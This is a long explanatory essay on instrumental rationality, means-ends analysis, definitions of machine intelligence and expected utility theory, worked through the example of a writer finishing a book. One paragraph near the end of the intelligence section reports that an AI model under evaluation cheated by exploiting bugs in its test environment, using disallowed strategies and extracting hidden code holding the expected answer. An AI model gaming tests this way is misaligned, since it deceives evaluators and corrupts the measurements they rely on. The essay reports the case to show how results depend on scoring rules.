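# Instrumental rationality: what decision theory captures and what it leaves out

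## What is instrumental rationality?

Instrumental rationality is taking suitable means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. Way's encyclopedia article *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who has decided to give up smoking. She is instrumentally rational when she stops buying cigarettes and spends less time around smokers, and she falls short if she takes no steps at all. Nearly everyone who writes about practical rationality, the rationality of actions and decisions, counts instrumental rationality as part of it. Philosophers disagree about how much else it includes, and some think it includes nothing else.

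Two accounts of instrumental rationality dominate the literature. One goes back to Immanuel Kant and concerns the step from willing an end to willing the means. The other is decision theory, a mathematical treatment of choice that uses preferences and probabilities and does not represent ends separately.

### Ends, means and wants

Suppose a writer with a full-time job has one year to finish a half-written book. Finishing the book is her end. An end is what an agent is trying to do or bring about, so it can be an action (finishing the book) or a state of affairs (the book's being finished). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), philosophers often use the word for either without saying which. Her end also leaves open how good and how long the book has to be. Sergio Tenenbaum (2023), in *Precis of rational powers in action*, uses book-writing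 as his example of an indeterminate end, one that does not settle in advance everything that would count as achieving it.

Philosophers use the word "means" for actions. For a writer who wants to finish a book, opening her laptop at six in the morning is a means, while the laptop itself is only a tool. A means can help cause the end, as an hour of outlining on Sunday helps her write Monday's pages faster. It can also be part of the end, as writing chapter nine is part of writing the book. It can make the end possible, as asking her manager for a month's leave might, or prevent something that could stop her, as backing up her files does. A means doesn't have to be certain to work, so applying for a grant that most applicants fail to get can also be one.

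Some means are necessary, as writing the missing chapters is for finishing the book. The writer probably also has several sufficient sets of means to choose from, such as working early mornings all year, working weekends plus the month's leave, or resigning in January. Way holds that instrumental rationality plainly requires the necessary means, and therefore some sufficient set, but that what it requires beyond this is less clear. The best means to one end, considered alone, is not always the one to take, because people have other ends. Even if flying is the best way from London to Paris, a traveller may sensibly take a slower route that lets her visit friends. Similarly, resigning may be the surest way to finish the book, but the writer also needs to pay rent.

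Philosophers constantly refer to three attitudes when discussing such cases, and ordinary speech does not clearly distinguish them. A desire is a want. On a given evening the writer may want both to work on chapter nine and to see a film on the last night of its run. She cannot do both, so she will not take the means to satisfy one of her desires, and Way sees nothing irrational in that. An intention is a settled commitment to act, and is subject to stricter requirements. If she intends to write tonight but takes no step towards doing so, or intends both to write and to sit in the cinema, she has made a mistake.

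A preference ranks one option or outcome against another. The writer prefers a finished book and a tiring year to an unfinished book and a restful one. A person can have a preference without intending to act on it. The writer may prefer winning one literary prize to winning another without planning to enter either.

### Coherence and good reason

Someone who asks whether it would be rational for the writer to spend Sunday on chapter nine could be asking whether doing so would fit with her other attitudes, or whether she has good reason to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates these questions from the start, and many disputes about rationality are between people who are answering different ones.

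Suppose a writer intends to finish her book this year and believes she will finish only if she now intends to ask for leave, but does not intend to ask. Her attitudes are incoherent, and people can agree on that even if they disagree about whether the book is worth finishing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) uses the term "structural rationality" for freedom from such incoherence, which can involve much more than means and ends. Fogal and Risberg's *Coherence and Incoherence* gives the coherent example of someone who intends to go for a run, believes that this requires getting out of bed, and intends to get out of bed. It also gives the incoherent example of someone who prefers strawberries to apples, apples to cherries, and cherries to strawberries. The Kantian tradition concentrates on combinations of intentions and beliefs like the first, and decision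 theory on combinations of preferences like the second.

Coherence can also be local, meaning that an intention fits some of a person's attitudes but not others. The Stanford entry on instrumental rationality describes a smoker who wants health above everything but intends, out of habit, to have a cigarette, and believes that he must light up to do so. His intention to light up fits his intention to have a cigarette but conflicts with his desire for health.

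Questions about a person's reasons need different evidence from questions about whether his attitudes are coherent. A man who stakes his life savings on a horse race may have consistent beliefs and desires, but there are still strong reasons against the bet. A reason is also weaker than an "ought". A writer can have some reason to see a film even if she has stronger reasons to stay at her desk.

The standard illustration of the gap between coherence and reasons is a madman who wants, more than anything else, to start a nuclear war. He intends to start one, and he knows that pressing a certain button is both necessary and sufficient. If he intends to press the button, his attitudes are coherent, both pairwise and as a whole. Philosophers disagree about whether he has any reason to press it. On a desire-based theory, a person's reasons depend on what would best satisfy her strongest present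 desires for things she wants for their own sake, so the madman ought to press the button. On a value-based theory, reasons depend on what is worth achieving, regardless of who wants it, so presumably he ought not to. The case shows that calling the madman coherent leaves open whether he has reason to press the button. It does not decide between the two theories, because a convinced defender of the desire-based view can accept its ugly conclusion.

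What is coherent for an agent to do can differ from what she has reason to do, even when her ends are not in doubt. Suppose a woman wants a gin and tonic and believes the bottle in front of her holds gin, but it holds petrol. Mixing it with tonic is coherent. Yet on a version of the desire-based theory in which reasons depend on her actual circumstances, she has no reason to do it. So "suitable", in the definition of instrumental rationality, can mean suitable given what the agent believes or suitable in fact.

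Philosophers disagree about how far rationality involves responding to reasons, as opposed to just being coherent. One argument for restricting it to coherence uses the case of Lois, who doesn't know that the fish in front of her contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but it would be odd to call her irrational for eating it. Others reply that rationality requires responding only to reasons that the agent's evidence puts within her reach, and Lois's evidence gives no hint of the salmonella. In *Which Reasons?*, Fogal and Worsnip (2021) think that these evidence-relative reasons are the most promising basis for an account of rationality as responding to reasons, but they deny that coherence amounts to responding to reasons of any kind. This combination seems the most useful one to work with, because it allows that a person can be incoherent without failing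 to respond to reasons, and vice versa.

When applied to ends, substantive rationality contrasts with instrumental rationality and means having ends that one has good reason to have. Tenenbaum imagines being intent on erecting a monument to Jakob Fries, a minor German philosopher, in his back garden. The project may well be stupid, but a theory of instrumental rationality concerns only whether he pursues it coherently and efficiently. In an example the economist Amartya Sen used to show the limits of such a theory, a man is cutting off his toes with a blunt knife, and a purely instrumental adviser recommends a sharper one.

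Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, drew a similar-looking distinction in *Economy and Society*, but he used it to classify kinds of action. An action is instrumentally rational (*zweckrational*) when the person uses her expectations about things and other people as conditions or means for reaching ends she has worked out. It is value-rational (*wertrational*) when she acts from a conscious belief in the worth of the conduct itself, on ethical, religious, aesthetic or other grounds, whatever its prospects of success. If the writer works on her book to earn the second half of an advance, Weber would call her action instrumentally rational. If she writes because she believes someone must record what happened to her grandmother's village, and would go on with no hope of a publisher, her action is value-rational.

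Weber does not judge whether the belief is right. A fanatic can act value-rationally, so calling an action value-rational does not imply that the agent has good reason to have that end. Weber also saw that the boundaries between the kinds are not sharp. People may begin a rain dance to bring rain and continue it as something worth doing in itself, and the writer's hour at her desk before work could change in the same way.

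### Comparing theories of instrumental rationality

Theories of instrumental rationality have such different starting points that it is hard to see where they disagree. Tenenbaum's scheme divides each theory into three parts. The first is the attitudes it takes as given, meaning that none of them is open to rational criticism on its own. The second is the output, which is what practical reasoning ends in. The third is the principles that link the two, some for getting from the given attitudes to the output and others for ruling out bad combinations.

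Haase (2023), in *Tenenbaum on instrumental reason and the end of procrastination*, restates this as input, output and connecting principles. The choice of input fixes the theory's standard of success, as Brunero explains in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*. If desires are the input, an agent succeeds, roughly, by satisfying her desires.

| | Attitude taken as given | Output | Linking principles |
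|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian means-end principle | Willing (intending) an end | Willing the means | Whoever wills an end wills the means she believes necessary for it |
| Decision theory | Preferences among outcomes | Choice of an option | Choose the option with the highest expected utility; keep preferences consistent with the axioms |

Expected utility, in the lower row, is the average of the values an agent attaches to an option's possible outcomes, with each value weighted by the outcome's probability. The probabilities are her credences, or degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1.

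The upper row also needs explaining. Kant wrote of the means that are in fact indispensable, but most philosophers now substitute the means that the agent believes indispensable, since nobody is incoherent for neglecting a step she has never heard of. Philosophers also disagree about what willing is. Brunero takes it to be intending, for both ends and means. On his account, if one intends an end and believes that one will achieve it only if one intends a certain means, rationality requires that one intend the means. Tenenbaum reads the Kantian principle as linking one pursuit to another, as in "I am making a cake, so I am making the batter". He devised the scheme, and his own theory has intentional action in both places, so he has a stake in how others fill it in, though the scheme itself seems to treat his rivals fairly.

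On the Kantian principle, if the writer intends to finish the book and believes that she must give up her Sundays to do so, she has to intend to give them up or else revise the end or the belief. This holds however much she values the book compared with her Sundays. Decision theory starts from that comparison. Its input is her ranking of ways the year might go (book finished and friends neglected, book late and friends content), and its output is a choice among the options open to her now. Nothing in the decision theory row represents her already being in the middle of writing a book.

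Neither row restricts the content of the input, at least when each attitude is considered on its own. Tenenbaum makes this a condition on any theory of instrumental rationality and calls it the Toleration Constraint. Such a theory may require people to pursue what they care about efficiently and coherently, but may not prescribe what they care about.

Skilled means-taking is often called "strategic," a word with two senses. In the first, a strategic agent plans far ahead, as the writer does when she sets aside half the year for drafting and half for revising. In the second, which is usual in game theory, an agent chooses in view of what others will choose, knowing that they may be doing the same. The writer does this if she requests leave in June because she expects a colleague to want July. A castaway rationing his food is strategic only in the first sense, and someone playing a single round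 of rock-paper-scissors only in the second.

### Is it the whole of practical rationality?

The most ambitious claim about instrumental rationality is that it is the whole of practical rationality. Philosophers usually call this view Humean, after David Hume. Suppose the writer could finish on time by copying two chapters from a dead colleague's unpublished draft, that no one would ever find out, and that honesty serves none of her ends. If the Humean view is true, her plagiarism may be wrong, but it involves no mistake in reasoning. As Way points out, acting morally would then be rational only for people whose ends it happened to serve.

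If the claim is only about coherence, it means that instrumental incoherence is the only kind of practical incoherence. That looks false, because it also seems incoherent to believe that one ought to do something and refuse to intend it, or to intend two things that one believes cannot both happen. If the claim is about reasons, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three readings of it, which differ considerably in strength.

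On one reading, the claim that all practical reason is instrumental means that the only truth about reasons is some principle by which they pass from ends to means. For example, if a writer has reason to finish her book, she thereby has reason to write chapter nine. But such a principle is conditional, so it can't give her a reason to finish the book in the first place. If it were the only truth about reasons, nobody would have a reason to do anything. A philosopher who says that all practical reason is instrumental can hardly mean this, unless he is a sceptic about practical reasons altogether.

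Another reading is that all reasons are instrumental. On this reading, a reason to act is always that the act would help bring about some desired or valuable state of affairs. Defenders of the desire-based theory have to accept this. Defenders of value-based theories can accept or reject it, because some of them think an action can honour or respect something valuable without bringing anything about. For example, the writer might keep a promise to her dead grandmother to leave one story out of the book. The grandmother will never know, and it is hard to name a state of affairs that the omission promotes, other than the promise being kept.

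The remaining reading is that all deliberation is about means. People can reason about how to get what they ultimately want, but not about whether to want it. On the desire-based theory, a person who reflects on her ultimate ends is mostly finding out what she desires. She still makes a mistake by the theory's own standard if she intends to bring about something that does nothing for her strongest desires. But the theory excludes the thought that those desires might themselves be for the wrong things. A value-based theorist will insist that people have that thought and are sometimes right.

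Way distinguishes the desire-based view from what he calls instrumentalism, the claim that the principles of instrumental rationality are the only principles of practical rationality. Instrumentalists cannot rely on the transmission of reasons, for the reason already given, but they can appeal to a broader kind of coherence and say that being practically rational is just having attitudes and actions that fit together. David Gauthier and James Dreier have defended views of this kind, and Dreier takes the axioms of decision theory to be the only principles required. So one can hold that practical rationality is only coherence while staying neutral on where reasons come from.

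The claim about reasons also doesn't entail the claim about deliberation. The writer might agree that every reason she has is a reason to bring something about, and still spend an evening asking whether the finished book will have been worth the year it took.

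## In what sense is intelligence the solving of means-end problems?

A person can be clear about her end without knowing how to reach it. Many early researchers in artificial intelligence understood intelligence as the ability to find a way to reach such an end. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture, gives the classic version of this view. They held that people measure a system's intelligence by how well it achieves stated ends when its environment is varied, difficult and complex.

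### A test and a generator

In Plato's *Meno*, Meno asks how Socrates can look for something he does not know, and how he would recognise it if he found it. Newell and Simon answer that recognising a solution and producing one are different abilities. Stating a problem means specifying a test, which every solution must pass, and a generator, a process that produces candidates. Solving the problem means producing a candidate that passes the test.

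Anyone who knows the rules of chess can tell whether a king is in checkmate, but nobody has a procedure that produces only winning moves. Players instead consider legal moves and estimate, often wrongly, which lead towards a win. They do this within what Newell and Simon call a problem space, a representation of the possible situations, including the starting point and the goal, together with the moves that turn one situation into another.

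A system with unlimited computing power could examine every candidate solution at once. People and actual computers can examine only a few at a time, so it matters which they try first. Newell and Simon therefore conclude that intelligence, for a system with limited resources, lies in "making wise choices of what to do next".

Such choices are possible only if the problem contains a pattern the solver can detect. Suppose a thief faces a lock with three dials of ten digits each. If the lock gives no sign until it opens, he may need 1,000 attempts, and a cleverer thief could do better only by luck. If each dial clicks at the right digit, he needs at most 30.

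An equation such as 7X + 3 = 2X + 18 contains even more information. A simple generator would try numbers for X until one worked. A better generator compares the equation with the form of a solution ("X = some number") and removes the differences. It subtracts 2X from both sides to get 5X + 3 = 18, subtracts 3 to get 5X = 15, and divides by 5 to get X = 3. Each step brings the equation closer to that form without changing its solution. Newell and Simon use the general version of this example to introduce means-ends analysis.

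### Means-ends analysis

Means-ends analysis was central to the General Problem Solver, a program that Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw created in about 1957. According to the reference page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, the program could try to transform one object into another, reduce a difference between two objects, or apply an operator to an object. An operator is an action that turns one situation into another. The program also needed a table linking differences to operators. The method runs as follows:

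1. Compare the present situation with the goal and find a difference.
2. Pick an operator that reduces that kind of difference.
3. If some precondition of the operator does not yet hold, make that precondition a subgoal and return to step 1 with it.
4. Once the preconditions hold, apply the operator and compare again. Stop when no difference remains.

Suppose chapter nine of the writer's book needs details from letters in a town archive. Those details are the difference between the chapter she has and the chapter she wants, and reading the letters would supply them. But the archive opens only on weekdays, when she is at work, so getting a weekday off becomes a subgoal. She could get one by requesting leave, but her employer accepts requests only on a form. She can fill in the form tonight, so she does, and then works back up through the subgoals until she is reading the letters.

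The Kantian principle applies once someone believes a means is necessary. Means-ends analysis is a way of discovering means, but the subgoals it produces are necessary only given the operator the solver has picked. If the archivist would send scans, the writer would not need a day off. A good problem solver must therefore be ready to drop a subgoal when she finds a better operator.

Means-ends analysis is a form of heuristic search, which means exploring a problem space using rules of thumb, or heuristics. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, divides heuristics into two kinds. Some favour an action before the solver knows its outcome, and others evaluate an outcome so that the solver can decide whether to continue or back up. Ohlsson, a psychologist who trained in Newell and Simon's methods, thinks heuristic search is still the core of what psychologists understand about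 how people solve unfamiliar problems, but he also thinks that Newell and Simon's attempt to find general problem-solving strategies failed.

### Why subgoals cannot always be solved one at a time

The natural strategy of achieving several subgoals one after another fails in a simple case described by the computer scientist Gerald Sussman. Block C sits on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. The solver can move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, so the obvious subgoals are to get A onto B and to get B onto C.

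| Order of work | Moves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A on B first | C to the table, A onto B | B cannot go onto C until A comes off B again |
| B on C first | B onto C | A is now under both other blocks, so B has to come off C again |
| Subgoals interleaved | C to the table, B onto C, A onto B | The tower is complete in three moves |

In the successful plan, the solver moves C to free A. It then leaves the subgoal of getting A onto B unfinished while it puts B onto C, and finally puts A onto B. A solver that always finishes one subgoal before starting the other will never find this plan. It can still build the tower by undoing its own work, which takes five moves if it starts by getting A onto B.

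The difficulty comes from assuming that the subgoals are independent, not from the size of the search. Three blocks can stand in only 13 arrangements, so a computer could try all of them almost instantly. Later planning programs avoid the problem by working out the order of steps as they go. A partial-order planner, for example, leaves steps unordered until it finds a reason to order them. Here, C has to leave A before B goes onto C, and B has to go onto C before A goes onto B, because a block cannot move with another on top of it.

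The writer faces the same difficulty if she wants both to polish chapter three and to merge it with chapter four. If she polishes first, she will probably have to redo much of the work after merging the chapters.

### How fast search grows

If each situation allows b moves and a solver looks d moves ahead, there are b^d lines to consider (b multiplied by itself d times). In the algebra example b was 1, so the search never branched. A chess position allows roughly 35 legal moves on average, so a search four moves deep (two for each player) covers 35^4, or about 1.5 million, lines. A search eight moves deep covers 35^8, or about 2.25 trillion. A computer that examined a million lines a second would take a second and a half for the first search and 26 days for the second. A computer 35 times as fast could search only one move deeper in the same time.

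Considering fewer moves at each position helps far more. With three moves per position, there are 81 lines at depth four and 6,561 at depth eight. Newell and Simon report that grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, while the chess programs of their time sometimes explored a million. They attribute much of a master's skill to recognising perhaps 50,000 patterns on the board that suggest suitable moves. So how much someone searches is a poor measure of her intelligence, since a person who knows enough about a problem hardly needs to search.

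Newell and Simon therefore doubted that a fast computer would play good chess by brute force, that is, by examining huge numbers of lines with little selectivity. They accepted that no theory ruled it out, but thought twenty years of experience made it unpromising. In 1997, however, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue, which relied heavily on fast search, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Newell and Simon had underestimated how far brute force could go in chess, but they were right about how fast search trees grow. Many problems, including the writer's, have far more than 35 options at each step.

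### Legg and Hutter's measure

Deep Blue could do almost nothing except play chess. As Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out, Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. After surveying some 70 definitions of intelligence, they settled on the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) identifies this breadth as what distinguishes their approach from one that looks only at how well an agent optimises reward. Their formula for the universal intelligence of an agent π is, in slightly simplified notation:

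Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π, the agent, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given everything the agent has observed, done and received so far.
- μ, an environment, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given the same history. A reward is a number from 0 to 1 that indicates how good the agent's current situation is.
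- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, averaged over the possible courses of events according to their probabilities.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
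- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Legg and Hutter need weights because there are infinitely many environments, and a sum that weighted them equally would be useless. They give simpler environments more weight so that the measure rewards agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence.

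Suppose one environment has a complexity of 5 bits and another has 30. Their weights are 1/32 and about one billionth. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one adds about a billionth to its score, while a crude learner that earns 0.5 in the simple environment adds 1/64. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

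The measure also favours planning. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a playground slide. An agent at the bottom can rest for a small reward or climb for no reward. After climbing, it slides down and receives a much larger reward. Over two turns, climbing and sliding yields more than five times as much reward as resting twice. An agent that considers only its next reward will keep resting, but one that considers its next two rewards will climb, because climbing is a means to the slide.

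Doing the intelligent thing doesn't guarantee success. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Answering "Yes" wins the note in each of the first twelve rounds, but in round 13, unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot him if he says it. They still consider "Yes" the intelligent answer in that round. Their formula averages over environments, which reduces the influence of luck in any one of them.

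Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. This makes the original measure unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly, so *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) offers an approximation. Legg and Hutter also acknowledge that changing the reference computer can change which of two agents ranks as more intelligent, though they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents.

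Newell and Simon include "some limits of speed and complexity" in their description of intelligent action. Legg and Hutter think such limits have no place in a definition of intelligence. If the limits are unavoidable, they argue, mentioning them is unnecessary. If someone invented a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to call the resulting machines unintelligent just because they did not have to economise on resources. And a rat with human problem-solving abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Legg and Hutter even accept that an impossibly large table of precomputed answers would be intelligent if it performed well enough.

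The rat example is persuasive about how people use the word "intelligence". But Newell and Simon also explain how a limited system succeeds, which Legg and Hutter deliberately leave open. The writer has a year, a job and limited mental capacity, so an account of how she should finish her book has to consider the time and effort that thinking takes. She may have to settle for a plan that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing.

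### Bostrom's definition

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He chooses this meaning because he wants to predict what artificial agents would do, and he uses it to argue that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal.

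Bostrom distinguishes intelligence in this sense from richer ideas of rationality. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who does not care about pain on any future Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but observes that the man might still be highly intelligent, because he could be extremely good at getting what he prefers, for example by scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays.

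Being good at finding means is different from taking them. The writer who never decides to ask for the leave she needs may have worked out exactly how to persuade her manager, so she can be good at means-ends reasoning and still be instrumentally irrational. Someone else might plan badly but conscientiously take the few means he can think of, and his attitudes would be coherent even though he would be unlikely to succeed. Bostrom's definition is therefore better suited to comparing what agents can do than to judging whether a particular agent is being rational.

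### What the three accounts take as given

Newell and Simon, Legg and Hutter, and Bostrom all start with an agent that already has a goal. In Legg and Hutter's framework the goal is always to maximise reward, and the environment determines what produces reward. They don't let the agent determine this because a perfect agent with complete control of its own rewards would give itself the maximum forever, which would make the measure of intelligence meaningless. They compare this to a person taking drugs. They think a more accurate framework would include a separate system for judging how well things are going, but for simplicity they make it part of the environment.

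They also assume there is a test of whether, or how far, the agent has achieved its goal. The writer can check whether she has written 80,000 words, but she cannot tell from the word count whether she has finished the book she wanted to write. Her end is indeterminate, and she will probably settle what counts as achieving it partly by writing. By Newell and Simon's definition, she has not yet fully stated her problem, even though she has been pursuing her end for months.

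How a problem is represented can matter as much as the search for a solution. Newell and Simon illustrate this with a checkerboard of 64 squares, which 32 tiles can cover if each tile covers two adjacent squares. If two diagonally opposite corners are cut off, the problem is whether 31 tiles can cover the remaining 62 squares. Trying every arrangement would take a very long time. But opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each tile covers one square of each colour, so a solver who thinks in terms of colours can see with almost no searching that no arrangement will work.

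Newell and Simon admitted that researchers knew little about how a system could find such a representation. Nearly four decades later, Ohlsson still called the theory of heuristic search "seriously incomplete", and wanted research on where people's problem spaces and strategies come from. Legg and Hutter let an agent model its environment in any way, but they specify in advance what it can observe and do. Bostrom's definition could cover skill at finding good representations, though he does not explain what that skill involves.

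A defender of these accounts could reply that finding a representation or a test is another means-end problem. Newell and Simon suggest something similar when they say that the checkerboard solver may have moved the search into a space of possible representations. This reply is good up to a point, since the writer can treat the proper length of her book as a problem and compare similar books. But then she needs a way to tell whether a length is suitable, and if she searches for that too, she will need another test. At some point she has to rely on a judgement that she did not reach through such a search.

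A June 2026 measurement illustrates how much can depend on the test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model itself runs. METR found that the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the testing environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

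METR made three estimates from the same data, changing only how it treated the attempts in which the model had cheated. When it counted them as failures, as it normally does, the estimate was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

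## How does decision theory turn the pursuit of ends into maximisation?

Suppose a writer has two plans for finishing a book. She could take a year of unpaid leave, which would probably get the book finished but would cost her that year's income. Or she could keep her job and write in the evenings, which would protect her income but make her less likely to finish. Means-ends analysis is not enough to choose between these plans, since either could get the book finished but neither is certain to. Decision theory compares them by combining how likely each result is with how it ranks in her preferences.

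### Acts, states and outcomes

Thoma's *Decision Theory* sets out a choice in the standard way, as a table, using the example of whether to spend a year living on a boat that may not be seaworthy. The rows are acts, the things the agent can do. The columns are states, the conditions outside her control that affect how each act turns out. Each cell contains the outcome of that act in that state.

In the writer's decision, the states differ in how much work the book still needs. She gives a probability of 0.5 to a year of evenings being enough, 0.3 to only a year of full days being enough, and 0.2 to neither being enough.

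| | Evenings are enough (0.5) | Only full days are enough (0.3) | A year is too short (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take leave | Book alone: 0.7 | Book alone: 0.7 | Neither: 0 | 0.56 |
| Write in the evenings | Book and income: 1 | Income alone: 0.4 | Income alone: 0.4 | 0.70 |

The number beside each outcome is its utility. The last column comes from the expected-utility formula:

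EU(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A, S), summed over every state S

- P(S) is the agent's credence in state S.
- u(A, S) is the utility of the outcome that act A produces in state S.

Taking leave gives her a 0.8 chance of a finished book without income, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Writing in the evenings gives her a 0.5 chance of both a finished book and income and a 0.5 chance of income alone, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70. According to expected utility theory, she should write in the evenings.

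Evenings remain the better choice even if she has been much too optimistic about how well she writes after work. If her chance of finishing in the evenings is p, the expected utility of evenings is p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.6p, which exceeds 0.56 as long as p is more than about 0.27.

Taking leave is the better means to the book, but it comes out as the worse choice because the book, like her income, counts only through her ranking of outcomes. In effect, decision theorists ask which gamble on the whole year she prefers instead of how she can reach her end.

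### Building utilities from gambles

The first people to calculate expectations of this kind were interested in gambling and averaged money. Nicolas Bernoulli found a game that makes this look absurd. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of game adds a dollar to the average (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the expected prize is infinite, but most people would pay only a small amount to play. Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer independently proposed averaging utility instead, partly because an extra dollar seems to matter less to someone who already has many. That left the problem of how to measure utility.

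The writer needs a measure of the distances between outcomes as well as a ranking of them. She ranks book and income first, then book alone, then income alone, then neither. The numbers 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0 fit this ranking as well as the ones in the table do, but with them the expected utility would be 0.72 for leave and 0.55 for evenings, which would reverse the recommendation.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, measured these distances using gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates their method with holiday destinations, but it also works for the writer. We set the utility of her best outcome, both book and income, at 1 and that of her worst, neither, at 0. She then chooses between book alone for certain and a gamble that gives her both with probability p and otherwise neither. If p is close to 1 she will take the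 gamble, and if it is close to 0 she will take the book. She is indifferent when p is 0.7, so the utility of book alone is 0.7. She is indifferent between income alone and the same gamble when p is 0.4, so the utility of income alone is 0.4.

The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the choice of zero and unit on a temperature scale. Multiplying all her utilities by 10 and adding 5 gives 15, 12, 9 and 5, and evenings still beat leave, by 12 to 10.6. Calling one outcome "twice as good" as another is therefore meaningless. But the ratios between differences in utility are the same on every scale, so the step from income alone to book alone is always as large as the step from book alone to both. Utilities also can't be compared between people, because a colleague with exactly the same preferences between gambles might find all four outcomes wonderful, or all four dreary.

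All this assumes that people value a gamble at the average of its prizes' utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms will rank gambles as if she did. In the table below, A ≽ B means the agent likes A at least as much as B, A ~ B means she is indifferent, and [p: A, B] is a gamble that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. The letters can stand for outcomes or further gambles.

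| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | She can compare any two options | A ≽ B or B ≽ A |
| Transitivity | Her comparisons form a consistent order | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Continuity | Some gamble between a better and a worse option is exactly as good as one in the middle | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then B ~ [p: A, C] for some p |
| Independence | Mixing the same third option into two others doesn't change which she prefers | A ≽ B if and only if [p: A, C] ≽ [p: B, C], for any C and any p above 0 |

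Philosophers dispute whether rationality requires anyone to obey these axioms, but what follows if someone does obey them is a matter of proof. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0.
2. For any other outcome, Continuity guarantees a gamble between best and worst that she likes exactly as much. The probability of the best outcome in that gamble becomes the outcome's utility.
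3. Take any gamble and replace each of its prizes with the matching gamble between best and worst. By Independence, these replacements make no difference to how much she likes it.
4. The result is a gamble with only two possible prizes, the best outcome and the worst. The total probability of the best outcome equals the expected utility of the gamble she started with.
5. Of two gambles between best and worst, she prefers the one with the higher chance of the best. So she prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility.

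Leave gives the writer a 0.8 chance of book alone, which is as good to her as a 0.7 chance of everything she wants. Leave is therefore as good to her as a 0.56 chance of everything, and evenings are as good as a 0.70 chance. Expected utility is perhaps easiest to understand as this equivalent chance of getting everything she wants.

Such a result is called a representation theorem because it shows that a certain kind of function can represent a person's preferences. Conversely, if the expected value of some utility function represents her preferences, they must satisfy all four axioms.

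### What Savage and Jeffrey add

Von Neumann and Morgenstern take probabilities as given, as they are in a lottery with numbered tickets, but the writer has no such probabilities for her book. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to derive both her credences and her utilities from her preferences, if they satisfy a longer list of axioms.

Savage relied on the fact that people would rather stake a prize on a likelier event. Suppose the writer can choose to receive £100 if evenings are enough or £100 if a fair coin lands heads. If she prefers to stake the prize on evenings, she thinks evenings are more likely to be enough than the coin is to land heads. If she is indifferent, her credence that evenings are enough is 0.5. This inference would fail if £100 were worth more to her in one case than in the other, or if she would switch sides for a prize of £1,000, so Savage's axioms rule out both. His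 sure-thing principle plays a role similar to that of Independence. When she compares two acts, she should ignore any state in which they have the same outcome.

Savage's result is strong, since it yields a single set of probabilities. But it requires the agent to have preferences over some strange acts, because for every outcome there has to be an act that produces it in every state. One of the writer's acts would have to give her a finished book and a full income even in the state where a year is too short to finish the book, and Completeness would require her to rank this act against the others. Thoma's example is an act that makes her very happy even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow.

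Savage's formula also works only if the act doesn't affect the probability of the states. The writer's table meets this condition, because taking leave doesn't change how much work the book needs. She might more naturally have drawn the columns as "I finish" and "I don't finish", but that table would mislead her if she used the same probability of finishing in both rows. Writing in the evenings has the higher utility in each column (1 against 0.7, and 0.4 against 0), so it would have the higher expected utility even if it gave her almost no chance of finishing.

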